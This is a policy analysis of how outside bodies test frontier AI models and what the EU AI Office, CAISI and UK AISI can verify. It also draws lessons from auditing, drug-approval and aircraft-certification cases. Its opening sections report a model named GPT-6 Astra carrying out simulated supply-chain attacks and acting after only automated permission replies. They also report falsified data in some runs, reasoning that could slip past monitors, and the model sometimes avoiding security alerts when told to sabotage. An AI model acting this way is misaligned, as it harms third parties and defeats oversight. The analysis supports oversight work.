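UK AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before its release. OpenAI had the main finding by 3 September, when the release began, because it described the tests in the system card it published that day. The card's change log lists no later addition of that passage. The exact day on which OpenAI received the results isn't public. UK AISI published its own account of the model's misbehaviour on 28 September, the day OpenAI announced that it had shelved Astra's successor.

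The institute had built a new test around a kind of misconduct that had recently occurred in real life. It gave Astra a hard hacking exercise in a simulated environment where internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and watched for supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker slips harmful code into software that other people install. Astra could not reach any real system. It misbehaved in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions did not mention the internet, and in two of 500 when the instructions ruled out internet use more explicitly.

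Clearer instructions therefore removed most of the problem. The remaining two runs matter because a company may run an agent like this many thousands of times. OpenAI also reported that Astra often asked for permission before acting, but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies, even when it had recognised them as automated.

The later publication added a comparison with older models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for Astra, 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for GPT-5.5. The system card gives 12% for Astra, but the two figures may cover different sets of runs. Astra's ranking above the older models is more informative than either figure, because OpenAI had presented it as an improvement in alignment. OpenAI called it the world's "most intelligent and aligned model"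 in its launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*.

The software security company Socket pointed out in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that the post left out the institute's findings. A customer who read only the post would have learned that, in one of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond its authorised target 48% of the time and Astra never did.

| Tester and measure | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
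|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, runs that went beyond the authorised target | 0% | 48% |
| OpenAI, flags for serious misbehaviour in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 34 | 73 |
| Apollo Research, runs with falsified data | 0.17% | 36% |
| UK AISI, runs with a completed supply-chain attack | 29.2% | 6.3% |

Three of the four rows support OpenAI's description, including one from an outside evaluator. In a separate test, UK AISI also found no case of Astra sabotaging AI safety research. One plausible explanation for the remaining row is that OpenAI had trained Astra to avoid known failures, while UK AISI looked for a different one. Another is that Astra suspected it was in a simulation. UK AISI treated this suspicion as the main limitation of its results, but thought the model might attempt the same thing outside a simulation.

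In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 after a decline on its own tests but released Astra, which did worse than Sol on UK AISI's test. Those choices are hard to reconcile with a simple rule that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one. One fair explanation is that OpenAI may not have seen the comparison with Sol before launch, since its card gave only Astra's results on that test. Another is that UK AISI had switched off the safeguards OpenAI designed to block the kind of attack tested. A company can also reasonably weigh one bad result against several good ones. But OpenAI decided how much weight to give the outside result, and nobody else could make it justify that decision before the launch.

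A body with that authority might have asked OpenAI to run the institute's test with the safeguards on, or to put the result in the launch post. Either would have taken days. It's less likely that the body would, or should, have blocked the model on this evidence alone.

UK AISI ran out of time to test whether Astra could use unwritten reasoning to get past monitors while working as an agent. OpenAI relies partly on automated monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can pause a conversation. The institute found that Astra could do more than Sol without writing its reasoning down, and estimated that it could solve maths problems this way that take people about 31 minutes, up from about four minutes for Sol. This finding doesn't appear to have prompted the monitoring system, which OpenAI attributes to its experience of using Astra internally. OpenAI's own tests partly addressed whether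 Astra could get past the monitors. When instructed to commit sabotage and hide it, Astra sometimes avoided the top-priority alert that would have paged the security team. An independent check of the monitors would have been worth having before the public started using the model.

The same sequence occurred with GPT-6.2 Astra. UK AISI published its results on 1 December, two weeks after the release, and OpenAI said the institute had tested a pre-launch version, according to TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli İngiltere'nin en gelişmiş siber testini beş saatte*. The institute had spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five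 hours*.

A longer access window would have made little difference to that finding, which the institute could reach in a day. Earlier publication could have helped people who defend computer networks. After the results came out, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned that some business networks could now be at risk and told organisations to treat risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. Organisations could have used that advice two weeks sooner. The delay may have done limited harm, since UK AISI had again tested without the safeguards that ordinary users face. But the case shows that a test can be useful to the public without changing a release.

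### Why the public hears about some cases and not others

These cases are a biased sample that can either overstate or understate how common problems are. Staff complain anonymously to journalists when they are unhappy enough to risk their jobs, but nobody leaks news of a test that went smoothly and finished on time. Eight sources are enough to establish that a problem existed at OpenAI in early 2025, but not to show how many of their colleagues agreed. Other complaints may never become public, because outside evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish and employees have careers to protect.

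Companies choose which successes to describe, and when. OpenAI gave the news of Astra's slowdown to Axios first. It announced the shelving of GPT-6.1 a day before its annual developer conference, in a month when Altman had publicly backed a slower pace of development. These choices don't make the news false, and the timing also had a drawback for OpenAI, which went into the conference with one product fewer. But a developer that drops a model for commercial reasons has no testing success to describe, and one that launches over its testers' objections has good reason to keep them private.

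Publicly known cases can be badly misleading about how often developers act on test results. Suppose two developers each plan 20 launches, and tests raise serious concerns before every one. The first developer delays five models and releases 15, while the second delays 16 and releases four. Each announces four of its delays, and insiders at each reveal three releases that went ahead despite the concerns. The public sees four delays and three releases from each developer, although the first acted on its tests 25% of the time and the second 80%.

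A company's disclosures deserve more weight when they embarrass it. Anthropic gained nothing obvious by reporting that Apollo had declined to assess its model, and OpenAI would have had an easier launch without UK AISI's findings in its system card. But both companies had already decided to let outsiders evaluate their models and to report what they found, and a developer that invites no outside evaluators has no such findings to disclose.

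## What overseers can check for themselves

To avoid relying on what a company chooses to disclose, an overseer has to test the model itself or at least check the company's tests. Few overseers can do much of either. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal powers, but its safety unit has only about 40 people, and there is no public sign that it ever got access to Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model whose hacking abilities alarmed European officials in spring 2026. CAISI and UK AISI have run dozens of evaluations, but only because companies let them.

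### Staff, money and computing power

Henna Virkkunen told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employs more than 140 people, over 40 of them in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. Press reports from late July gave slightly lower counts for the unit. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36, and tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, which drew on Politico, reported 37.

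The unit has to check how the largest American and Chinese developers assess their models' risks. tportal reports that it had no permanent head from mid-2024 to the end of 2025. The Commission then appointed Matthieu Delescluse, an official with a doctorate in neuroscience and long experience in telecoms policy but none in AI safety.

The EU AI Office's safety and compliance units together employ 71 people and expect about 40 more posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. That would bring the total to about 111. The group Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose AI by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, although the two counts may not cover the same jobs.

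The official figures for CAISI cover its funding but not its staff numbers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In *NIST Budget Update*, NIST budget officials Gates and Szakal (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million for the 2027 financial year. IFP, a US think tank, puts the 2026 figure at about $15 million because it includes part of a loan from another government fund. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told Congress in January that CAISI could "benefit from more resources" (FedScoop, 2026).

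IFP estimates that a technical employee costs CAISI about $350,000 a year, including overheads. At that rate, $11 million would pay for 31 people and leave nothing for computers or support staff. IFP thinks CAISI needs $84 million to do everything the administration has asked of it. IFP is arguing for more funding, but its estimate isn't obviously inflated, because IFP assumes that a set of tests will last many years without major updates. GPT-6.2 Astra beat UK AISI's simulated company network sooner than the institute had expected.

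UK AISI is the best funded of the three. In 2025 it reported a budget of £66 million a year, close to what IFP recommends for CAISI, and more than 100 technical staff.

"Not stated" in the table marks a figure missing from these sources. The body may have published it elsewhere.

| Body | Staff | Annual budget | Testing so far | Legal right to an unreleased model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office, safety unit | Over 40, mostly technical | Not stated | Not stated | No clear right; can evaluate models on the market |
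| CAISI | Not stated | $11.0 million; $28.0 million requested for 2027 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | None |
| UK AISI | More than 100 technical staff (2025) | £66 million (2025) | More than 30 models by the end of 2025 | None |

The numbers in the fourth column aren't directly comparable, because CAISI may have evaluated some models several times.

These figures don't show how much computing power each body has. IFP's budget for a fully equipped CAISI includes nearly $6 million a year for computing, equal to 8% of staff and overhead costs. One part of OpenAI's search for jailbreaks in GPT-6 Astra used 200,000 chip-hours, which at $2 an hour would cost $400,000, or nearly 4% of CAISI's official 2026 budget. A developer can spare an overseer this cost by letting it use the model for free, but the developer then controls how much testing the overseer can do.

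### From the developer's test to the AI Office

Suppose a developer gives a new model 500 attempts at a hacking exercise, and the model attacks systems outside the exercise in 60 of them. That is 12%, about the rate UK AISI found in its test of Astra. The developer chooses the exercise, the model version, the instructions and the tools. The developer's staff or another AI model then reads the transcripts and decides which attempts count as attacks on outside systems.

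Under Measure 7.3 of the EU Code, the developer has to report this result to the AI Office and explain how it ran and scored the test. It must also describe how it tried to draw out the model's full abilities, and compare the model's risks with and without safeguards. It must attach at least five random transcripts, plus any others that matter for understanding the risk. The report also covers how much time and what resources the company's own testers and outside evaluators had, so officials could learn if an evaluator had only three days.

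| Part of the Model Report | What the AI Office can do with it | What it can't know from the report |
|---|---|---|
| Random transcripts | Score them again | Whether the company really drew them at random |
| Score and description of the test | Rebuild the test and run it on the released model | Whether any difference comes from the test or from changes to the model |
| Results from a version without safeguards | Read them, or ask for access to that version | Whether it would get the same results |
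| Efforts to draw out abilities | Read the description | What better prompts or tools would have found |
| Outside evaluators' reports | Read those available | What confidentiality terms kept out |
| List of evaluations | Read it and ask about gaps | Which tests the company dropped |

Scoring the transcripts again is the cheapest check, but five are too few to find a rare problem. Suppose the developer's scoring had missed all 60 attacks, so that it reported none. Five random transcripts would include at least one attack only 47% of the time. In general, if a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of attempts, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* random transcripts is

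1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

| Share of attempts with the behaviour | Chance of seeing it in five transcripts | Transcripts needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 12% | 47% | 24 |
| 1% | 5% | 299 |
| 0.17% | 0.8% | 1,761 |

The last row uses the rate at which Astra falsified data in Apollo Research's test. Samwald and colleagues would let the AI Office ask for more transcripts. Asking for 24 would take almost no effort, and officials could read them in an afternoon.

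Running the test again is much harder. The Code requires the company to describe the tasks but not to share them, so officials might have to build their own version. They could then try it on the public product. If the model attacked nothing, the developer might have fixed the problem, its filters might have blocked the attacks, or the new exercise might have been easier. To tell these explanations apart, officials would need the original tasks and the version of the model that the developer tested.

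Overseers cannot discover an omitted test by sampling transcripts, however many they read, because the company first decides which results are relevant enough to report. For example, a company might run ten tests, get an alarming result from one, and leave that test out because its staff decide, perhaps correctly, that it was badly designed. Even a random sample of transcripts from the other nine would not reveal the tenth.

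Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that the office can't see decisions such as what counts as a conclusive test and when to stop testing, because companies don't have to disclose them as decisions. This is mostly true of the Model Report. But signatories of the Code must also keep track of the "key decisions" in their risk assessment and show them to the AI Office on request, so an official who asked about discarded tests might get an answer.

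The office can go on to evaluate a model itself if the company's information is insufficient, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. An obvious gap in the company's report may prompt this, but it is hard to know when to ask for more, because a report that omits a whole line of testing can look complete.

### Too little information and too much

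Overseers can come to depend on a developer's material without anyone lying or taking a bribe. *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains why lobbyists spend so much time on politicians who already agree with them. In this account, lobbyists supply these allies with research, political intelligence and labour. Legislators have limited time to divide between issues, and this help lets them make progress on one issue with less effort. They then do more work on that issue without changing their opinions.

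They wrote about the US Congress, but a small testing body faces a similar choice. Suppose it has 100 days of staff time, and can either build an evaluation itself in 20 days or run one in five days with the developer's tools and an engineer to answer questions. It could complete five evaluations alone or 20 with help. Taking the help is sensible, and the 20 results might all be correct. But the body would spend all 100 days on dangers for which developers had already built tools, and its staff would have no time to test for one the developers had missed.

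Demanding more documents to escape this dependence can backfire, as Wagner (2010) explains in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*. She defines information capture as the excessive use of information, and of the burden of handling it, to gain control over regulators' decisions. US agencies have to consider the comments they receive on a proposed rule, and courts can overturn the rule if the agency ignores an important comment. Companies therefore have good reason to submit as much as they can. Groups with less money stop taking part because they can't keep up with the volume.

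The AI Office could ask for more transcripts than its staff can read. Suppose a Model Report covers 30 evaluations and the office requests 1,761 transcripts from each, enough to catch very rare behaviour. At ten minutes per transcript, a unit of 40 people would need five and a half weeks to read them all, with no time for any other company's report. The office could have an AI model read them first, but it would need to know how often that model missed something, and the best model for this might come from the company under review.

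Information capture doesn't require bad faith. A company that sends an overseer 50,000 transcripts may only be trying to answer the overseer's question. The transcripts help if the overseer can search them and decide which to read; otherwise they obstruct oversight. A complete list of tests, with the reason for each one the company dropped, might take two pages and be more useful than most of the transcripts.

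There is some evidence that people who work on AI policy worry about these forms of influence. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 experts about regulatory capture in the United States, meaning industry influence that makes regulation serve private interests instead of the public. They counted how many interviews identified each channel of influence:

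| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | 15 |
| Advocacy | 13 |
| Academic capture | 10 |
| Information management | 9 |
| Cultural capture through status | 7 |
| Media capture | 7 |

Information management is closest to the problem of an incomplete Model Report, and about half the interviews identified it. The counts show what these experts consider plausible, not how often companies manage information this way or whether it works. The sample is also small, and the interviews were about policymaking. An official who reads test results might face less pressure than a legislator writing a bill, or might depend even more on the company's engineers.

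### Access that depends on consent

Voluntary access can produce a lot of testing. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its earlier ones with OpenAI and Anthropic, and these allow testing in classified environments, according to The Decoder. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) described the new agreements as a sharp change for an administration that had put rapid innovation first.

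Administration officials soon told CAISI to pause public reports on its model reviews while they carried out President Trump's June executive order, according to Wall Street Journal reporting cited in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*. A 26 June letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026) raised the reported halt with two senior White House officials. During such a pause, CAISI can still tell a company about a flaw in private, but customers and foreign regulators can't see or use its findings.

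CAISI also depends on the administration for its leadership. Its previous director, Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic and OpenAI, left after four days, and Tom's Hardware reports that he was forced out. An evaluator can be financially independent of AI companies and still have little control over its own leadership or publications.

UK AISI's access to new models depends on the US government as well as on companies. In September 2026, the United States reportedly asked laboratories to withhold new models from the institute until American testers had seen them. If a company has already fixed its launch date, testing one after the other leaves less time for whoever goes second. With ten working days before launch, CAISI and UK AISI could each have all ten if they tested in parallel, but if CAISI went first and took seven, UK AISI would have three.

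The request might help explain why Anthropic didn't give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but the link is uncertain. Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that the institute was among the first organisations outside the United States to test the original Mythos. Its access had clearly got worse since then.

From the start, the EU had more trouble getting access to Mythos. Anthropic previewed the model in April 2026 and limited it to selected institutions, which used it to find and repair security flaws under a programme called Project Glasswing. The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that by May the Commission had tried for weeks to get access without success. OpenAI was sharing its own cyber model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, with the AI Office. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission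 access to new model* reported that, according to a Commission spokesperson, once the office's enforcement powers began in August, it would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

Anthropic then agreed to let ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, join Project Glasswing, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026). ENISA still had no access by 1 July because the US government had restricted exports of the model, as the Commission confirmed in MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). On 10 September, the Commission announced that ENISA had Mythos 5 and was testing it. The agency would not get the newer Mythos 5.1.

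ENISA got access to Mythos more than three months after Anthropic offered it and about five months after the preview. ENISA had already received OpenAI models, including GPT-6 Astra, according to The New Indian Express's *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026), so the normal speed of European bureaucracy doesn't fully explain the delay.

None of these announcements gave the AI Office itself access to Mythos Preview or a later version. The AI Office has to judge whether Anthropic assessed and reduced the model's risks. ENISA helps organisations defend their networks and can use Mythos to find weaknesses in their software. It could pass on what it learns, but searching for software flaws is not the same as evaluating Anthropic's safety claims.

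It is hard to tell whether the AI Act helped ENISA get access. The access came within six weeks of the AI Office gaining its enforcement powers, so the threat of a formal demand may have influenced Anthropic. But the White House had also eased its restrictions by then, and the Commission credited "constructive engagement" with the company. The office would also have had a weaker claim to this model, because its powers are clearest for models on the EU market and Anthropic offered this one only to selected organisations, mostly American.

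The US government had similar problems. IFP reports that CISA, the agency responsible for protecting critical infrastructure, still had no access to Mythos weeks after its release. CAISI's agreements didn't guarantee that other parts of the government could use the model when they needed it.

### The case for letting developers do most of the testing

A developer knows things about its model that no overseer could learn in a week. It has every checkpoint and all the training data, and its engineers may remember why they abandoned a test. It can also spend far more on computing than any public body here. If overseers repeated all of the developer's work, they would waste money and delay the launch, and they might do the work worse.

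The Code's division of labour, in which the company runs the tests and the AI Office checks them, is therefore reasonable. A financial auditor likewise checks a company's accounts without redoing them. But an auditor can choose which transactions to inspect, while the AI Office starts with transcripts that the company picked. The office's role would be closer to an auditor's if it received a numbered list of every test run and chose which runs to inspect.

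Government testers are most useful when they know something the developer doesn't. A company can measure whether a model answers questions about nerve agents, but it may not know which steps have stopped real weapons programmes. Government specialists with access to classified records may know, and could find a danger that the company would miss however many times it ran its own test. IFP proposes that CAISI develop its chemical, biological and nuclear tests with the departments that have this expertise, and leave most general capability testing to industry, which already does it well.

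This is a good argument for CAISI's agreements and a reason a company might welcome government testers even when no law requires them. UK AISI has also shown that an outside body can contribute without classified information, by designing the test in which Astra carried out supply-chain attacks.

The argument gives less support to relying on consent alone. A developer has good reason to invite specialists who can find a flaw it wants to fix, but less reason to invite them when the launch is close and their findings would probably delay it. Secrecy also limits who can use what the specialists find. If CAISI discovers in a classified test that a model can help with a nerve agent, it can warn the developer and other cleared officials, but the AI Office may have to judge the same model from a report that omits the finding. The Code allows this omission through its exception for national security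 redactions.

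## Experiments and natural experiments from other regulated fields

Nobody has run an experiment that varied how long outside evaluators get with an AI model, or who chooses and pays them. The best causal evidence comes from other industries. In a randomised trial in India, pollution auditors reported much more honestly after factories stopped choosing and paying them. In the United States, drugs that regulators approved just before a deadline seem to have had more safety problems later, although the data are disputed. The Boeing 737 MAX is a single case, so it can't establish cause in the same way, but it shows how a regulator that relied on the manufacturer's judgement missed a fatal flaw.

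### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996, the High Court of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution in the air and wastewater, and reported to the factory and the state regulator.

The system had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to be recertified every two years. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and could lose its certification for a false report. But the regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use for enforcement, and barely looked at them. Many auditors were evidently skipping some measurements. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a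 proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of plant, cost about 40,000.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. Their sample was all 473 eligible plants in the regions around Gujarat's two largest cities. For two years, 233 randomly chosen plants used a new system while the other 240 kept the old one. The new system had four parts:

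- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings on unannounced visits, typically ten days after the audit.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

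Near the end of the trial, the colleges also made surprise checks at plants under the old system, which let Duflo and colleagues compare the auditors' reports with actual emissions. The auditors reported that only 7% of these plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the colleges found that 59% did. The auditors' readings were also suspiciously similar, mostly between 75% and 100% of the limit.

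| Result | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to repeat checks | 19% | 14% |
| False reports that a plant met the limit, all pollutants | 29% | About 5% |

The new system therefore removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked under both systems at once. These firms reported more pollution at plants that hadn't chosen them than at plants that had, so the improvement didn't come mainly from attracting more honest auditors.

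About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants in the new system. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and at the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by less than three percentage points, which could easily have been chance.

The regulator's enforcement habits probably explain this pattern. It used its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was up to 1.5 times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was above ten times the limit. Honest audits changed what factories did where the regulator was likely to act on the results.

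The result for pollution is less certain than the result for honesty. Part of the difference comes from a few extremely dirty plants under the old system, and capping the top 1% of readings roughly halves the estimate, to 0.11 standard deviations. Duflo and colleagues think the extreme readings were real, because those plants had violated the limits before. The trial also lasted only two years, and the colleges might have started colluding with auditors in a longer one.

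Duflo and colleagues tested all parts of the reform together, so they can't say how much each one contributed, which is a bigger limitation for anyone who wants to copy it. Reported pollution rose by about 0.26 standard deviations when the accuracy bonus began, which hints that the bonus mattered, but the researchers hadn't randomised it separately. Auditors under the old system also became more accurate after a surprise check at one of their clients, which suggests that checking matters by itself.

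Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without repeat checks, an auditor can keep the higher fee and do no extra work. If factories still choose their auditors, auditors can win business through a reputation for leniency, even with occasional checks. A randomly assigned auditor can't take proper measurements if the fee doesn't cover laboratory costs. A reform that only paid auditors from a central fund could therefore fail without contradicting the trial's results.

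The full package seems to have been worth its cost. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that it cost about $1,300 per plant and brought $7,300 in benefits from cleaner air and water.

### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to speed up its reviews of new drugs. In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of new drugs within ten months, or six months for drugs it considers a priority. No law forces the agency to meet these deadlines, but missing them is embarrassing. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*.

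Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug Review Deadlines and Subsequent Safety Problems*, used the FDA's drug review deadlines as a natural experiment. The date a company submits its application fixes the deadline, so reviewers can't set a later one for a drug that worries them. They found that approvals bunched up in the weeks before the deadline. They then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at any other time, looking at what happened once patients were taking them.

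| Later problem | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 5.5 | 1.3 to 27.8 |
| New black-box warning, the FDA's most serious label | 4.4 | 1.2 to 20.5 |
| Manufacturer stopped selling at least one dosage form | 3.3 | 1.5 to 7.5 |

The odds ratio of 5.5 is imprecise because withdrawals are rare, so a few drugs can change it substantially. If 2% of drugs approved at other times are later withdrawn, the estimate implies a withdrawal rate of about 10% for drugs approved just before the deadline, with a confidence interval from under 3% to 36%. According to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*, one of the drugs approved close to a deadline was Vioxx, a painkiller withdrawn in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes.

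The FDA disputed both the data and the conclusion. Janet Woodcock, its drug chief, said the agency "won't approve a drug if we are not ready" and could always refuse. CTV News reported that Carpenter and colleagues rechecked their statistics and told the FDA they stood by the findings. A correction to the paper followed, which is another reason to treat the odds ratios as evidence of the effect's direction, not its size.

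In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (2012), Carpenter and other co-authors again found that approvals piled up before deadlines, and that the drugs approved then had higher rates of withdrawals, severe warnings and safety alerts. They also studied the FDA's advisory committees, which are panels of outside experts, and suggested that deadlines may cut into discussion late in a review. That would explain how a review lasting many months could still be rushed at the end.

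Another possible explanation is that the drugs approved just before the deadline were the difficult ones, since a company's submission date fixes the deadline but reviewers still decide when to finish. This is less likely because the comparison group includes drugs whose reviews ran past the deadline, many of which were presumably difficult too. It remains possible, though, because reviewers may have let a deadline pass only when they had already spotted a problem.

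A drug's popularity could also distort the comparison. Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues found in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety* that drugs prescribed more often early on were more likely to get a black-box warning. If reviewers worked hardest to meet the deadline for drugs that many patients were waiting for, those drugs might have received more warnings simply because more people took them.

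Begosh and colleagues also compared drugs approved before and after the 1992 law and found no statistically significant difference in the rate of black-box warnings. They concluded that their evidence didn't support the claim that faster reviews had made drugs less safe.

This is weaker evidence against Carpenter and colleagues than it first appears, because faster reviews could be harmless on average even if approvals made just before a deadline are riskier. Suppose the FDA approves a fifth of drugs in a last-minute rush, and the rush doubles their chance of a later warning from 5% to 10%. The rate for all drugs would rise only from 5% to 6%, which would be hard to detect. The fees also paid for more reviewers, who may have made better decisions on the other drugs and so offset some of that rise.

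Carpenter's interpretation was that everybody works under deadlines, but the FDA's are a proxy for pressure to approve. If he is right, a longer review may not help, because the same pressure can build up before a later deadline. Making it easy for reviewers to miss the deadline when they have a reason would help more.

### What Boeing told the FAA about the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the 737 MAX as safe in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS, new software that pushed the nose down. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and in a different position, which made the plane less stable in some conditions.

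When certifying a new aircraft, the FAA lets some Boeing employees, called authorized representatives, judge on its behalf whether the company's systems and designs meet FAA requirements. These employees remain on Boeing's payroll. The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) describes several occasions when important information about the plane stayed inside the company.

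| What happened at Boeing | What happened to the information |
|---|---|
| In 2013, staff planned to describe MCAS as part of the plane's speed trim function, to avoid stricter certification and more pilot training | An authorized representative agreed with the plan |
| Boeing decided how to classify MCAS | It didn't class the software as safety-critical, so the FAA gave it less scrutiny |
| In 2016, an authorized representative raised concerns about faulty sensor data and about MCAS activating repeatedly | The representative didn't pass the concerns to the FAA, and Boeing didn't make adequate changes |
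| A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated wrongly, and found the result "catastrophic" | Boeing didn't tell the FAA or its customers |
| Boeing learned that a warning about disagreement between the two sensors didn't work on most of the planes | It kept delivering them without telling the FAA or pilots |

The simulator result is the most revealing of these. Federal guidelines assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds, but Boeing had evidence that one of its own test pilots had needed more than twice as long. No rule required the company to share that result.

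The classification of MCAS mattered even more, because it helped determine how closely the FAA would examine the system. Boeing classified the system before the FAA fully understood what it could do. MCAS was not on the safety-critical list, so an official who carefully reviewed everything on that list would still have missed it.

Boeing was also under heavy commercial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and tried hard to cut costs and keep to its schedule. The House Transportation Committee found cases, some involving other Boeing planes, in which FAA managers overruled their own technical experts and sided with the company. In a draft internal survey of FAA safety staff, 43% of respondents thought the agency delegated too much to industry, and 49% didn't believe that safety concerns would be addressed.

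Democratic staff wrote the report, and the committee's Republicans called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Its language is angry, but its main facts don't depend only on its writers' judgement. They had about 600,000 pages of records and two dozen official interviews, and they cite Boeing's emails and test documents for several of the points in the table.

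Boeing and the FAA have both suggested that the certification of the 737 MAX followed the rules. But the House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) describes MCAS's reliance on a single sensor as contrary to an FAA requirement. Depending on who is right, either the rules allowed a dangerous design or the people responsible for checking the design didn't enforce them.

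The case can't show how often delegation fails, because investigators studied the 737 MAX after it crashed and nobody wrote a comparable report on the many planes that delegated checks helped to certify without trouble. Commercial flying had become much safer over the two decades before the crashes. We also can't be sure that FAA engineers would have found the flaw if they had done all the work themselves. It is more certain that people at Boeing had noticed parts of the problem, and that the arrangement gave them too little reason to tell the regulator.

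The delay after the first crash is also relevant to how much regulators can rely on acting later. The FAA could have grounded the plane at any time but did so only on 13 March 2019, 135 days after the first crash and three days after the second. China, the European Union and Canada had already acted.

### How far the comparisons carry over to AI

In all three cases, as in AI, the company knows more about its product than the people checking it. The cases also differ from AI in important ways, and some of these differences make the evidence more worrying for AI.

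| Case | Difference from AI | Effect on the inference |
|---|---|---|
| Gujarat | Pollution has legal limits, and a second inspector can measure it again with standard equipment. Most AI dangers have no agreed limit or test. | Weakens it |
| Gujarat | Auditors under the old system often seem to have made up readings. There is no similar evidence about AI evaluators. | Weakens it |
| Gujarat | The regulator could shut a plant down. Most AI overseers can't stop a launch. | Weakens the case that honest reports would change what companies do |
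| Gujarat | Auditors reported to the regulator as well as the plant. AI evaluators often need the developer's permission to publish. | Strengthens it |
| Drugs | A drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it. An AI model can come out while outside testers are still working. | Cuts both ways |
| Drugs | The FDA reviews trials that the company has already completed. AI evaluators have to run their own tests during the access window. | Strengthens it |
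| Drugs | A developer can often repair a model after release, unless it has published the weights. | Weakens it |
| 737 MAX | Aircraft have settled test standards. AI developers largely choose their own. | Strengthens it |
| 737 MAX | A plane crash is obvious, and investigators can usually find the cause. Harm from an AI model may be harder to trace. | Strengthens the case for checks before release |

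The 80% fall in false reports is the Gujarat result that applies least well to AI evaluations, though it is the one people are most likely to quote. If only 5% of AI evaluations were misleadingly favourable, for example, an 80% fall would remove only four percentage points. METR already takes no payment from developers for its assessments, so paying it from a central fund would change little. It does depend on developers for access and for permission to publish, but the trial didn't test that kind of dependence. The trial does support the more general point that competent professionals can report differently on the same kind of plant when they no longer depend on its owner for work.

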